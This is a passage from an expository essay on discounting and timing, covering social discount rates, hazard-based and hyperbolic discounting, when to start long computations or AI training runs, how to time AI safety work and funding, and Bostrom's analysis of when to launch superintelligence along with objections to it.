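Greaves answers by asking separately whether a project is better than consuming the money now and whether it is better than investing the money elsewhere. Suppose ρ + ηg is 1.4%, other investments return 6%, and a sea wall returns 3%. Building the wall is better than consuming the money now, but investing the money at 6% for the same future people is better still. So the market return is the right test if the government would otherwise invest the money for them, and ρ + ηg is the right test if people would otherwise consume it. The two rates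 differ in this example because society is saving too little, and Nordhaus's charge of inconsistency works only if society is saving enough. Private returns also leave out harm to third parties, such as pollution, so they can overstate the return to society.

Some economists also argue that a democracy should respect the impatience people show in their saving. But that impatience is mostly about their own later years, and people not yet born take no part in today's markets.

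#### What experts recommend

In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey of more than 2,000 economists. Their preferred discount rates for climate policy ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. Drupp and colleagues later surveyed over 200 experts who had published on discounting, and asked about the parts of the rate as well as the total. For long-term public projects, the median recommendation was 2% a year and the mean was 2.3%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 10%, but 92% of the experts were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and over three quarters accepted 2%. At 2%, the $1 trillion of damage is worth about $138 billion today, much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's.

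The experts agreed less about ρ. Their most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Most also recommended a different discount rate from the one their own values of ρ, η and g implied. In their comments, they mentioned uncertainty, fairness between generations, and natural goods that will become scarcer as other goods become plentiful.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. The philosophers' median discount rate was 2.4%, and their mean of 2.27% matched the economists'. Their median ρ was lower (0.075% against 0.5%), but their median η was higher (1.25 against 1). With growth at 2%, these values give a discount rate of about 2.6% for the philosophers and 2.5% for the economists. In an updated version of Nordhaus's own climate model, both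 sets of values lead to policies that hold warming to about 1.4°C at the end of the century. Of the 29 philosophers who replied, only 11 named a discount rate, and almost half gave no numbers at all. Many were uncomfortable with the whole approach, so the agreement is among those willing to use it.

### The risk of not being there

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin use an example to explain why an animal should discount future rewards at all. A blackbird waits beside a bush for raspberries that will ripen in ten days, but a flock of crows may come first and eat them all. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the berries last t days is e^(−ht). With h at 5% a day, the berries have about a 61% chance of lasting ten days, so berries worth 100 units when ripe are worth about 61 now.

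The weight e^(−ht) is the one an exponential discounter with a rate of h would use. If the bird is also impatient, the two weights multiply:

e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

The rates ρ and h add up. In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari brought this into the theory of saving, for people who do not know how long they will live. From choices alone, an observer cannot tell a ρ of 4% and an h of 1% from a ρ of 1% and an h of 4%, yet the two cases call for different remedies. A net over the bush lowers h and makes waiting more worthwhile, but it does not reduce impatience.

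Stern's 0.1% annual chance of human extinction from causes other than climate change is a hazard of this kind. Over a century it adds up to nearly one in ten, but this reduces the weight of utility a century from now by only the same proportion. To justify a discount rate of 1.5% by extinction alone, one would have to think humanity has less than a one in four chance of surviving the next hundred years.

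Mintz-Woo argues that Stern's reasoning should lead to a higher discount rate, because extinction is only one of the outside events that can stop a policy from having its intended effect. There are other such events, but most of them threaten only some projects. For example, a cheap way of removing carbon from the air would make today's emission cuts less valuable but would not affect the value of a new reservoir. It seems better to include such risks in the estimate of each project's benefits, and to have the general discount rate reflect only disasters that would wipe out the benefits of nearly every project.

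Death is also too rare to explain most everyday impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those measured in people and animals. But a reward can be lost in other ways, most obviously through a broken promise.

A hazard rate need not be constant. Halevy (2005) suggests in *Diminishing Impatience* that someone may doubt whether a promise will last a week, but think that a promise kept for a year will almost certainly last another week. Suppose a promise has a 10% chance of failing on each of the first two days and a 1% chance on each later day. Someone with no pure time preference will take 100 units now over 115 in two days, because the 115 have an expected value of only 93. But she prefers 115 on day 32 to 100 on day 30, because waiting those two days adds only a 2% risk. These choices look like a hyperbolic discounter's.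 However, if the promise still stands on day 30, the risk of waiting two more days is still 2%, so she waits as planned. Halevy proves that an agent who updates its beliefs correctly keeps to its plans under any pattern of hazards, as long as its pure time preference is constant.

### When the right rate is unknown

Suppose an official thinks the right discount rate for the coming centuries is either 1% or 5% a year, with equal odds. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that one should average the discount factors instead of averaging the rates to get 3%. The effective rate is then the constant rate that gives the same average factor.

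| Delay | 100 units at 1% | 100 units at 5% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.0 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 2.96% |
| 10 years | 90.5 | 61.4 | 76.0 | 2.8% |
| 50 years | 60.8 | 8.7 | 34.8 | 2.1% |
| 100 years | 37.0 | 0.76 | 18.9 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | 13.7 | 0.006 | 6.8 | 1.35% |

Over a century the effective rate is about 1.7%, and 100 units are worth 18.9 today, compared with 5.2 at 3%. The rate falls with delay because compounding shrinks the present value in the 5% case until it hardly affects the average. In the long run the effective rate approaches 1%, the lowest rate the official considers possible.

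Uncertainty about future interest rates makes the effective discount rate fall over time only if that uncertainty is persistent. If a new coin toss set the rate at 1% or 5% each year, high and low rates would mix in every possible future, and the effective rate would stay at 2.96%. How persistent real interest rates are is partly a historical question. In *Discounting the distant future*, Newell and Pizer (2003) used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect. They compared a model in which rates follow a random walk with one in which rates tend to return to an average.

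Some governments use declining rates. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance set a rate of 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away, and a 2005 French report recommended 2% for everything more than 30 years away. Greaves notes that 4–6% is fairly common for shorter projects. Stern's 1.4% is therefore closer to the official rates for distant effects than to those for shorter projects.

#### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

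The economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. Someone who spends a dollar on a project gives up what that dollar would have earned elsewhere. After a century, it would have grown to $2.70 at 1% or $131.50 at 5%, an average of about $67. To match that average, the project must return 4.3% a year, and the required rate rises towards 5% as the delay grows. To prevent $1 trillion of damage in a century, Weitzman's method justifies spending up to $189 billion today, and Gollier's only $15 billion. Gollier called Weitzman's test arbitrary in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* (2009).

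Gollier and Weitzman settled the matter together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They point out that both calculations add up dollars from different possible futures as though a dollar did the same good in each. If capital earns 5% for a century, people end up far richer than if it earns 1%, so an extra dollar does them less good. One should therefore weight each future by the marginal utility of a dollar in it, as well as by its probability.

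In the simplest case, η equals 1, and people who plan well consume the same amount today whatever the return. An extra dollar today is therefore worth the same to them in either future, and Weitzman's figure of 18.9 is exactly right. A century later, people in the 5% future consume about 49 times as much as those in the 1% future, so an extra dollar does them a forty-ninth as much good. Weighting the two equally likely futures by the good a dollar does in each gives about 98% of the weight to the 1% future and 2% to the 5% future. With these weights, the average in Gollier's calculation falls from $67 to $5.30, which is again a rate of about 1.7%.

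For other values of η, the two methods still agree and the rate falls towards its lowest possible value, but the starting weights differ from the probabilities. The proof assumes that people plan their consumption optimally and that the return, once known, never changes. According to Greaves, most economists who have since written on the puzzle accept something like Weitzman's conclusion but disagree about why and when it holds.

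#### Volatility

Marginal utility also explains why ordinary ups and downs in consumption lower the discount rate. If η is 2 and consumption next year is equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower than now, an extra unit will do 4 times as much good as now in the bad case and 0.44 times as much in the good one. On average it will do 2.2 times as much good, even though average consumption has not changed. A unit that is sure to arrive is therefore worth more when future consumption is uncertain, which is why people keep savings for emergencies.

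When growth varies randomly from year to year with swings of size σ, Drupp and colleagues give the discount rate for a sure benefit as

ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

With ρ at 1%, η at 2, average growth at 2% and swings of 6%, the last term lowers the discount rate from 5% to about 3.9%. An estimate by Gollier puts the average effect across the world at about one percentage point.

Volatility in the reward itself has the opposite effect. It lowers the growth rate that a risk-averse agent should count on, so even a perfectly patient one may take a risky reward early. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to give more weight to safe future benefits and less to risky ones.

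### Unknown hazards and the hyperbolic curve

In 1998 Peter Sozou applied the same kind of averaging to hazards. His agent faces a constant hazard but does not know how high it is. For each possible h, the reward has a chance of e^(−ht) of lasting t days, and the agent averages these chances over all the hazards it thinks possible. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the condition under which the average is exactly hyperbolic. It holds if the agent thinks low hazards likelier than high ones, with probabilities that fall off exponentially around a mean of k:

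∫ (1/k)·e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral runs over all hazards from zero upwards. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general version with an extra parameter n, which is larger when the possible hazards are less spread out. The average is then (1 + kt/n)^(−n). This is the simple hyperbola when n is 1, and it approaches the exponential curve as n grows and the agent becomes surer of h.

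With k at 0.1 per day, the weights are 1/(1 + 0.1t), the same as those of the agent who planned to wait for 115 units on day 32 and then took 100 on day 30. Sozou's agent makes the same plan on day 0. But if both rewards are still available on day 30, it infers that the hazard is probably low, because a high hazard would probably have destroyed them by then. Its expected hazard falls from 0.1 to 0.025 per day, and its weight on a two-day wait becomes 1/(1 + 0.025 × 2), or about 0.95. The 115 units are then worth 109.5, so it waits for them.

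Surviving to day 30 raises the chance of reaching every later day by the same factor, so the relative weights of any two later days stay the same, which is all that time consistency requires. Dasgupta and Maskin say that such an agent becomes even more resolved to keep its plan as the date approaches. In this example its resolve doesn't change, because the later reward is worth 9.5% more than the earlier one on both day 0 and day 30. Either way, unknown hazards can explain why someone's answers on a single day look hyperbolic, but not why people change their minds about an unpleasant task as it draws near.

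Halevy, crediting the economist Omar Azfar, notes that an unknown discount rate, unlike an unknown hazard, leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose Weitzman's official, equally unsure between rates of 1% and 5%, considers a project that will cost 100 units in a hundred years and return 102 a year later. The official approves it, because the 5% case carries almost no weight that far ahead and the effective rate for that one year is about 1.1%. If the official's successor a century later is still equally unsure, the required return will be nearly 3%, and the successor will cancel the project. Had 1% and 5% been hazard rates, a century of survival would have raised the probability of the lower one to 98%, and the successor would have gone ahead. The passage of time need not provide similar evidence about the right discount rate. If the successor does find out which rate is right, cancelling may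 be sensible and need not be inconsistent.

Dasgupta and Maskin propose explaining reversals by a different kind of uncertainty, about *when* a reward will come. Their blackbird can watch the raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both at once. Suppose the blackberries are worth 130 units and should ripen in twenty days, and that either fruit has a 3% chance of ripening on each day before it is due. With the crows' hazard still at 5% a day, the blackberries are at first worth 68 and the raspberries 66. The blackberries are worth slightly more because they have twenty days in which they might ripen early. By day nine neither has ripened. The raspberries are due tomorrow and are worth 95, while the blackberries have fewer days left in which to ripen early and are worth 86, so the bird gains by switching to the raspberries.

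Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals and people have evolved urges that suit situations like this one. The urge to switch to the nearer reward then leads them to choose badly when the dates are fixed and they have learned nothing while waiting.

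## When should work be left for later?

Like Kaufmann's student Betsy, an agent that doesn't discount at all may still do well to postpone work until it can do it faster. When a job is long and the tools for it improve quickly, the best plan may be to wait a year or more before starting.

### Waiting for a faster computer

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this happens for a scientist with a long calculation to run. The scientist has a fixed budget, buys one computer, and runs the calculation on it until it finishes. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, which is the version of Moore's law they use. After a wait of s months, the scientist can therefore buy a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast. If the calculation would take N months on a machine bought today, it will finish after

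s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Computing power grows by ln 2/18, or about 3.85%, a month. Each month of waiting therefore delays the start by a month but shortens the run by about 3.85%. Since 3.85% of 26 months is one month, waiting saves time as long as the run would take more than 26 months (exactly 18/ln 2). The scientist should wait until the run would take 26 months and then begin, or start today if it would already take less.

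A calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's machines should start after about a year. By then machines are 1.59 times as fast, so the calculation takes 26 months and finishes in month 38, which is 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once. The time saved grows quickly with the size of the job.

| Length on today's machine | Best wait | Finished after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
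| 20 months | none | 20 months | none |
| 26 months | none | 26 months | none |
| 41.2 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3.25 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 100 months | 35 months | 61 months | 39 months |

Waiting too long for a faster computer cancels out the time it saves. For a 40-month calculation, the best wait is about 11 months. Someone who waits two years before buying a computer will finish in month 40, the same as if they had started at once.

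The best start date doesn't depend on the discount rate, so two scientists who both want the answer as early as possible should start on the same day, even if one is far more impatient. But the rule assumes that the scientist can't do anything useful while waiting. Someone who already owns a computer could start on it now and move the half-finished calculation to a faster one later. The rule also assumes that a partial answer is worthless and that computers will keep improving at a known rate.

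### The longest useful training run

Developers train a large AI model by running a single calculation on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked in *The longest training run* how long such a run should last. They assume a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computing as possible by a deadline. Starting later leaves less time for the run but lets the developer use better chips.

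Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys grows at rate g a year, and that the developer starts L years before the deadline. The total amount of computing is the power of the chips multiplied by L. If the developer starts slightly later, the power rises at the proportional rate g while the time left shrinks at the proportional rate 1/L. The best start is where the two rates are equal, so

L = 1/g

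If computing power doubles every 18 months, this again gives 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues look for the earliest finish for a job of fixed size, while Sevilla and colleagues look for the largest job that can be finished by a fixed date. Both weigh the same growth rate against the length of the run.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 0.28, which makes the best length for a run 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a later run can get more out of the same chips. The best measurement available to them showed a 44-fold improvement over seven years, and including it shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing faster than either computing power per dollar or algorithmic efficiency. The table shows how the best length depends on what the developer gains by waiting.

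| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth rate | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The bottom two rows assume that a developer cannot add chips to a run once it has begun. If it can, it doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget, since it can spend new money as it comes in. The choice of algorithm, however, may be more or less fixed at the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add chips but cannot change the algorithm, and the best run lasted 10.2 months.

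Epoch AI, the research organisation that published this work, later updated its estimates of yearly progress to a factor of 3 for algorithms and 1.35 for chips. These correspond to growth rates of 1.10 and 0.30, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training runs of the largest language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, with plausible dates from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so after that point developers would need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

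More recent figures roughly match the earlier estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, although it measures the cost of using trained models, not of training them. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead, the best run would last less than five months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, spending on computing is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. A developer that had to wait for this money before starting should train for only four to five months. But these spending totals cover more than training, and Epoch AI thinks developers can now add new chips during a run.

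However, developers do not seem to choose the length of their runs this way. Across 95 training runs up to 2023, the average run used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years and got about half as much computing per dollar as the best chips would have given. New chips come out every year or two, while most runs last weeks or months, so a short delay usually gains nothing. The chips are also still useful after the run ends, so buying them shortly before a deadline is less wasteful than the model implies. Developers mostly weigh what further training would add against the attention and customers they would lose by releasing late.

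Sevilla and colleagues give a partial answer. If many developers start at different times, the one that releases the largest model in any given quarter will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not anyone calculated it. So 1/g limits the length of competitive runs, but it doesn't describe how developers choose that length. The limit fits the data reasonably well, since the longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, but this is weak support because many other theories would also predict runs shorter than a year.

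### Working towards an unknown deadline

A developer can usually set its own deadline, but people trying to make advanced AI safe need results before such AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. If they wait, they will understand the problem better, but they may run out of time.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed when to work on reducing *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a comparable disaster from which humanity never recovers. He pointed out that we are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lies elsewhere, that AI takes a different form, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same ten years of work would achieve more later, when the problem is easier to see.

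Ord distinguishes such direct work from work that builds capacity, which includes money, skills, political influence and the number of people who care about the problem. Capacity is useful whatever form the problem takes, so building it early is little affected by nearsightedness. It can also grow, and he thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. It is also better to find out early whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, because a correction then improves everything that follows.

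A worker faces the same choice when productivity rises over time but finished work also grows. Ord advised using the next decade mainly to build capacity and doing most of the direct research afterwards. He thought that specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that building capacity might have ten times as much. But he made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real or would persuade other academics to take it seriously. Some research also must go through many stages in order, so it needs an early start however many people join later.

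The advice depended on having time before human-level AI arrived. Ord relied on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of its arrival by 2040 or 2050, which was then 25 to 35 years away.

#### Spreading effort over possible deadlines

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. Most people thought the later period was much more likely. But if AI comes soon, only people already working on the problem will have had a chance to prepare, while a later arrival leaves time for many others to join.

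Nobody knew how hard the problem was, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work is then worth less the more work a problem will receive in total. If one problem will receive 1,000 years of work and another 10,000, one more year adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the first. The value of an extra unit of work for an early deadline, relative to a late one, is

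(relative likelihood) × (relative usefulness of work done today) × (how many times more work the late problem will receive)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each factor. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work for the early deadline was therefore about three times as valuable, although that deadline was less than a quarter as likely.

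This calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher until the deadline. The amount of work each problem has already received then matters instead of the time left. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so by this estimate work for the late deadline is about one and a half times as valuable as work for the early one. This argument is a version of Ord's case for building capacity.

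The estimates varied widely. The first calculation gives 0.12 instead of 3.3 with the lowest answer to every question, and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was clearly better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting the early deadline. The likelihoods have changed since then. If the two periods were equally likely, the median estimates would make work for the early deadline 15 times as valuable. But the field has grown a great deal, so an extra unit of work now adds less.

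In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord returns to the question with a shorter but very wide forecast. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% chance of its arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. He warns against planning for a single date. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, gives a 28% chance that such AI will arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

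Because the forecast is so wide, slow projects are still worth considering. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have its effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The chance of being too late works like any other hazard rate, and at this level it is too small to rule out a project whose benefit is several times larger than the alternative's. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have its effect should stick with it about half the time.

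Ord also accepts Cotton-Barratt's point that direct work is worth more while few people do it, and he urges governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety full time may be betting too heavily on short deadlines and neglecting projects that take five years or more. This advice seems sound for a group, which can divide its efforts between early and late deadlines. It is harder for one person to follow, since they cannot both spend five years on a doctorate and work on what may be needed next year.

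#### How fast to spend

A funder with savings faces a similar choice, because money invested now will pay for more research later unless AI arrives first. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* sets out a simple model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend. The model assumes that enough safety research will prevent extinction, but nobody knows how much is enough. The research must be done before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. If the median arrival date is 2050, donors in the model should spend at most about 3% of their capital a year. Even if the median date is only ten years away, they should spend at most 5%.

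In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) reached a more urgent conclusion with a more detailed model. A single funder starts with $4 billion and each year divides it between research, influence over the people who build AI, and savings. The savings grow by 20% a year at first, because new donors keep joining, and by 8.5% a year after a decade. Within a year, each extra dollar spent achieves less than the one before. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

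Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates. It also applies a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make its work useless. The table shows roughly how much of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

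| Making AGI safe is | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Of medium difficulty | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and up to 35% on some views, when they were spending 3% at most. If the problem is hard, the best rate of spending depends heavily on how much time is left. A funder with only a few years has to spend quickly to have any chance, while one with decades does better to save until it can afford to spend at the level where each extra dollar makes a large difference.

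The best plan's advantage over spending 4% a year also varies. It improves the chance of success by about 38% if the problem is easy and the median date for AGI is 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and the median date is 2050. The case for spending much faster therefore depends mainly on AGI arriving soon. A higher discount rate has the same effect as an earlier date, because it also makes savings less likely to be useful.

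The two models differ partly because they place different values on money left over after AGI. In the simple model, donors can spend leftover money on other good things, so they have a reason to hold some back. An earlier version without this feature recommended spending a much larger share each decade. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so any leftover money is wasted. Someone who doubts that money will matter after AGI should therefore lean towards Cook and Corlouer's higher figures.

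Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that they model other people's research poorly and hold the returns to spending fixed over time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks after they published, which cast doubt on their assumption about growth. They had named FTX's foundation as one of the main funders. In their model, losing half the starting money would lower the chance of success from about 32% to 22%.

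Other developments favour faster spending. Ord reports that the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period, which moves a funder towards the left of the table. Influence has probably also become more expensive. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the model's fund.

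### When to launch superintelligence

The same reasoning applies to launching the technology itself, which may become safer if people wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than any human and counts only the interests of people alive today. They have on average about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching now would kill everyone with probability x, it still increases life expectancy when

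(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for someone with a fatal illness. The patient may be right to accept a dangerous operation or to wait for a better surgeon.

Waiting is worthwhile while the chance of a successful launch grows faster than people die. Write m₀ for the yearly hazard of death before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ for the hazard afterwards (1/1,400), and k for the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

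(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety work halves it every year, k is about 0.69 and the launch should wait until the risk falls to 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years. If safety work reduces the risk by only a tenth each year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to 18.6%, which takes eight months. When progress is slower, it makes sense to accept a higher risk, because people keep dying during the wait.

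#### What discounting does

Bostrom then adds pure time preference, having already counted the risk of death separately. This puts ρ into the formula:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k)

A higher discount rate ρ lowers the risk at which one should launch, and so lengthens the wait, because most of the benefit of launching lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of a successful launch from 35 times what people stand to lose to less than twice as much. If safety never improved, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 44%.

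*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best length of time to wait before launching superintelligence under many combinations of assumptions. The table shows some of these results, including cases that assume life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today.

| Risk now | Yearly cut in risk | No discounting | 3% a year | 3% a year, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
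| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 7.5 months | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

Discounting hardly matters when safety improves quickly, because the wait is short anyway. It matters enormously when the risk is high and falls slowly.

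If life will be much better after the launch, impatience can instead favour launching earlier, because waiting postpones the better life. Suppose life afterwards is twice as good, the risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 9.2 years without discounting but 6.7 years at a discount rate of 3%. If the risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, discounting still lengthens the wait, from about 13 years to 27. So whether an impatient person should favour an early or a late launch depends on how good life will be afterwards and how fast the risk is falling.

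#### Where to put the delay

Bostrom doubts that safety will improve at a steady rate. Researchers can only guess at the design of a system that does not exist yet, which is Ord's nearsightedness again, but once they have it they can test it and even use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects safety to improve fastest just after developers build a capable system and before they release it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 5% a year for the five years before such a system exists, 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, 25% a year for another year, and then slowly. If the initial risk is 50%, developers should pause for 1.3 years after building the system. If they could also choose the pace of the earlier period, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": they should hurry to build the system, because safety work achieves more once it exists,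 and then pause before releasing it widely.

A pause may also come too early, drive the work to less careful developers, or turn into a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows why this matters when calculating the value of waiting. In its simplest case, a laboratory that pauses for safety research later resumes exactly the path it would have taken, only later. An extra month is then worthwhile if what the laboratory learns removes more risk from the rest of the path than the month itself adds. But a laboratory that waits will have more computing power when it resumes, so it may follow a different path. The better tools that made waiting worthwhile for Gottbrath's scientist can make AI development more dangerous.

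#### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people who value extra years less the longer they live, which lengthens the best wait somewhat, but this does not cover someone who wants humanity to continue after their own death. Häggström also thinks that nobody should take such a step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

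The life-expectancy calculation gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Many people who might consider the gamble would refuse the certain sacrifice, so life expectancy cannot be all they care about.

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, though his earlier work stressed their importance. Bostrom says that he has set them aside for later and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a deniability clause and fears that policymakers will use the conclusions anyway.

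Leaving out future generations changes the answer far more than most choices of discount rate. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that includes them, in which the danger of waiting is that some other disaster ends humanity first, not that people now alive will die. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year, the figure Stern used for extinction, the launch should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 29 years, compared with eight months when only people alive today count.

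## Can an agent plan coherently without discounting at all?

An agent that counts every future generation should wait decades longer to launch superintelligence than one that counts only people alive today, but each has a best launch date. If ρ is zero and the future is unlimited, however, some problems have no best plan because waiting longer is always better.

Suppose a fund of 100 units grows by 2% a year until its owner spends it, which she can do only once. Spending it in year 10 gives her 122 units of utility, in year 100 about 724, and in year 1,000 about 40 billion. Whichever year she picks, the next one is better, but if she always waits, she gets nothing, which is the worst result. Yet she is time-consistent, because her ranking of any two dates never changes.

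Putting a ceiling on utility only partly helps. Lattimore and Hutter's reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on never exceeds 1, but an agent that doesn't discount still has no best date to collect it. Unlike the owner of the fund, whose utility has no ceiling, this agent can at least get close to the maximum, since after collecting 0.99 it knows that waiting would have gained it less than 0.01.

An agent who doesn't discount can run into trouble even when the resource doesn't grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, attributed to the mathematician David Gale, of a cake that never spoils and has to last forever. Each extra bite on one date does less good than the one before, so an even division is better than an uneven one. But the only way to divide the cake evenly among infinitely many dates is to give each date nothing. If the utility of a slice is its square root, 100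 units of cake cut into 100 yearly slices give a total of 100, and cut into 10,000 slices they give 1,000. Cutting thinner slices always raises the total, but slices of size zero give a total of zero.

Undiscounted sums can also fail to distinguish between plans that clearly differ. One unit of utility a day forever and two units a day forever both add up to infinity.

One reply is that the future is finite, since humanity will die out at the latest when the universe runs down. Greaves reports this reply, which holds that it is perverse to base ethics for the actual world on paradoxes that arise only in distant possible worlds. But a planner who doesn't know the last date still has to decide how much to leave behind at whatever horizon she picks, and she can't do that without judging what might come after it. A constant hazard rate better represents an end at an unknown date. It makes the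 expected total finite if utility has a ceiling, but the owner of the fund still never spends it, because with a hazard of 0.1% a year the fund's expected value still grows by about 1.9% a year.

### Measuring the distance from bliss

Ramsey kept ρ at zero. He assumed that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and had the agent minimise the total shortfall from it instead of maximising total utility. Suppose one plan falls 10 units short this year and the shortfall shrinks by half each year, while another falls 6 units short this year and the shortfall shrinks by a quarter each year. Both give infinite total utility if Bliss is above zero, but their total shortfalls are 20 and 24, so the first plan is better, although it starts worse.

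This also gives a rule for saving, and Keynes's verbal argument for it is short. Suppose a nation saves £z a year. If it spends one more pound this year, it reaches next year's position 1/z of a year late, and its whole approach to bliss slips by the same amount. It therefore loses 1/z of a year of bliss and gains 1/z of a year at its present level. At the best rate of saving, that loss equals the good the extra pound does now, so

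saving × marginal utility = bliss − present utility

The interest rate does not appear in this rule, which Ramsey thought its most remarkable feature.

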